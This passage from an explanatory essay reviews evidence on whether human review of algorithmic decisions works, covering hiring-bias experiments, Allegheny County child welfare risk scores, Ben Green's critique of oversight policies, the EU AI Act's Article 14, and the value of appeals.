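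The participants were making imaginary hires and might have been more careful with real ones. Professionals don't seem to do much better, though. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. These professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair.

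Even a careful reviewer can miss bias, partly because they see one case at a time. If two applicants are equally good, choosing either is defensible, and the bias appears only when the same group is repeatedly rejected. Detecting it requires comparing rejection rates across groups, which is a job for an audit of the whole system, not for the person signing each decision.

A study of a real public service is more encouraging. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the workers saw with the ones the system should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong,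 even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit the case. They were experienced and had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't use. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little information beyond the CVs and the recommendation. Independent information is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to prove it. The errors also differed, because a slight preference for one group looks normal in each decision, while a score that is badly wrong for one family can look odd to someone who knows the case.

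### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many of these rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. He first objects that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, since they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice.

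The second follows from the first, because requiring oversight that doesn't work creates a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system too inaccurate or unfair to be trusted alone, and answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, even though others chose the system and set the workload. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

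Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency went ahead. For the Polish job centres, this would have meant testing, before the system sorted anyone, whether clerks corrected its mistakes.

Defenders of oversight rules say the failures come from bad conditions that can be improved. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer can be effective with enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The Polish clerks had little practical power, and the people in the hiring experiment had few facts. The child welfare workers had more power and more information.

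The AI Act also provides a fair reply to the second objection, that oversight excuses bad systems. Under Article 14, oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Human sign-off can't legally make up for failing those requirements. But this reply depends on enforcement, and regulators can't start enforcing the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027.

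Both sides want evidence that human review works, but they disagree about what an agency should do until it has that evidence. Green says it should wait. That seems right for decisions to stop benefits, because a mistake can leave someone without money for rent and the office can keep using its old procedure in the meantime. Waiting is less convincing where the old procedure was careless or biased, because continuing to use it also harms people.

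Green's evidence also bears less on appeals than on signatures. A reviewer who signs 180 rejections has the same information as the system, and almost all of the cases look routine. An applicant who contests a rejection brings something new, such as a certificate that the assistant misread, and the reviewer has a single case and a specific reason to doubt the rejection. Appeals can't replace checks on the system, because they miss everyone who doesn't know that a system was involved or has no energy to argue. But a small employer may correct more mistakes by reading three appeals properly than by signing 180 rejections in half an hour.
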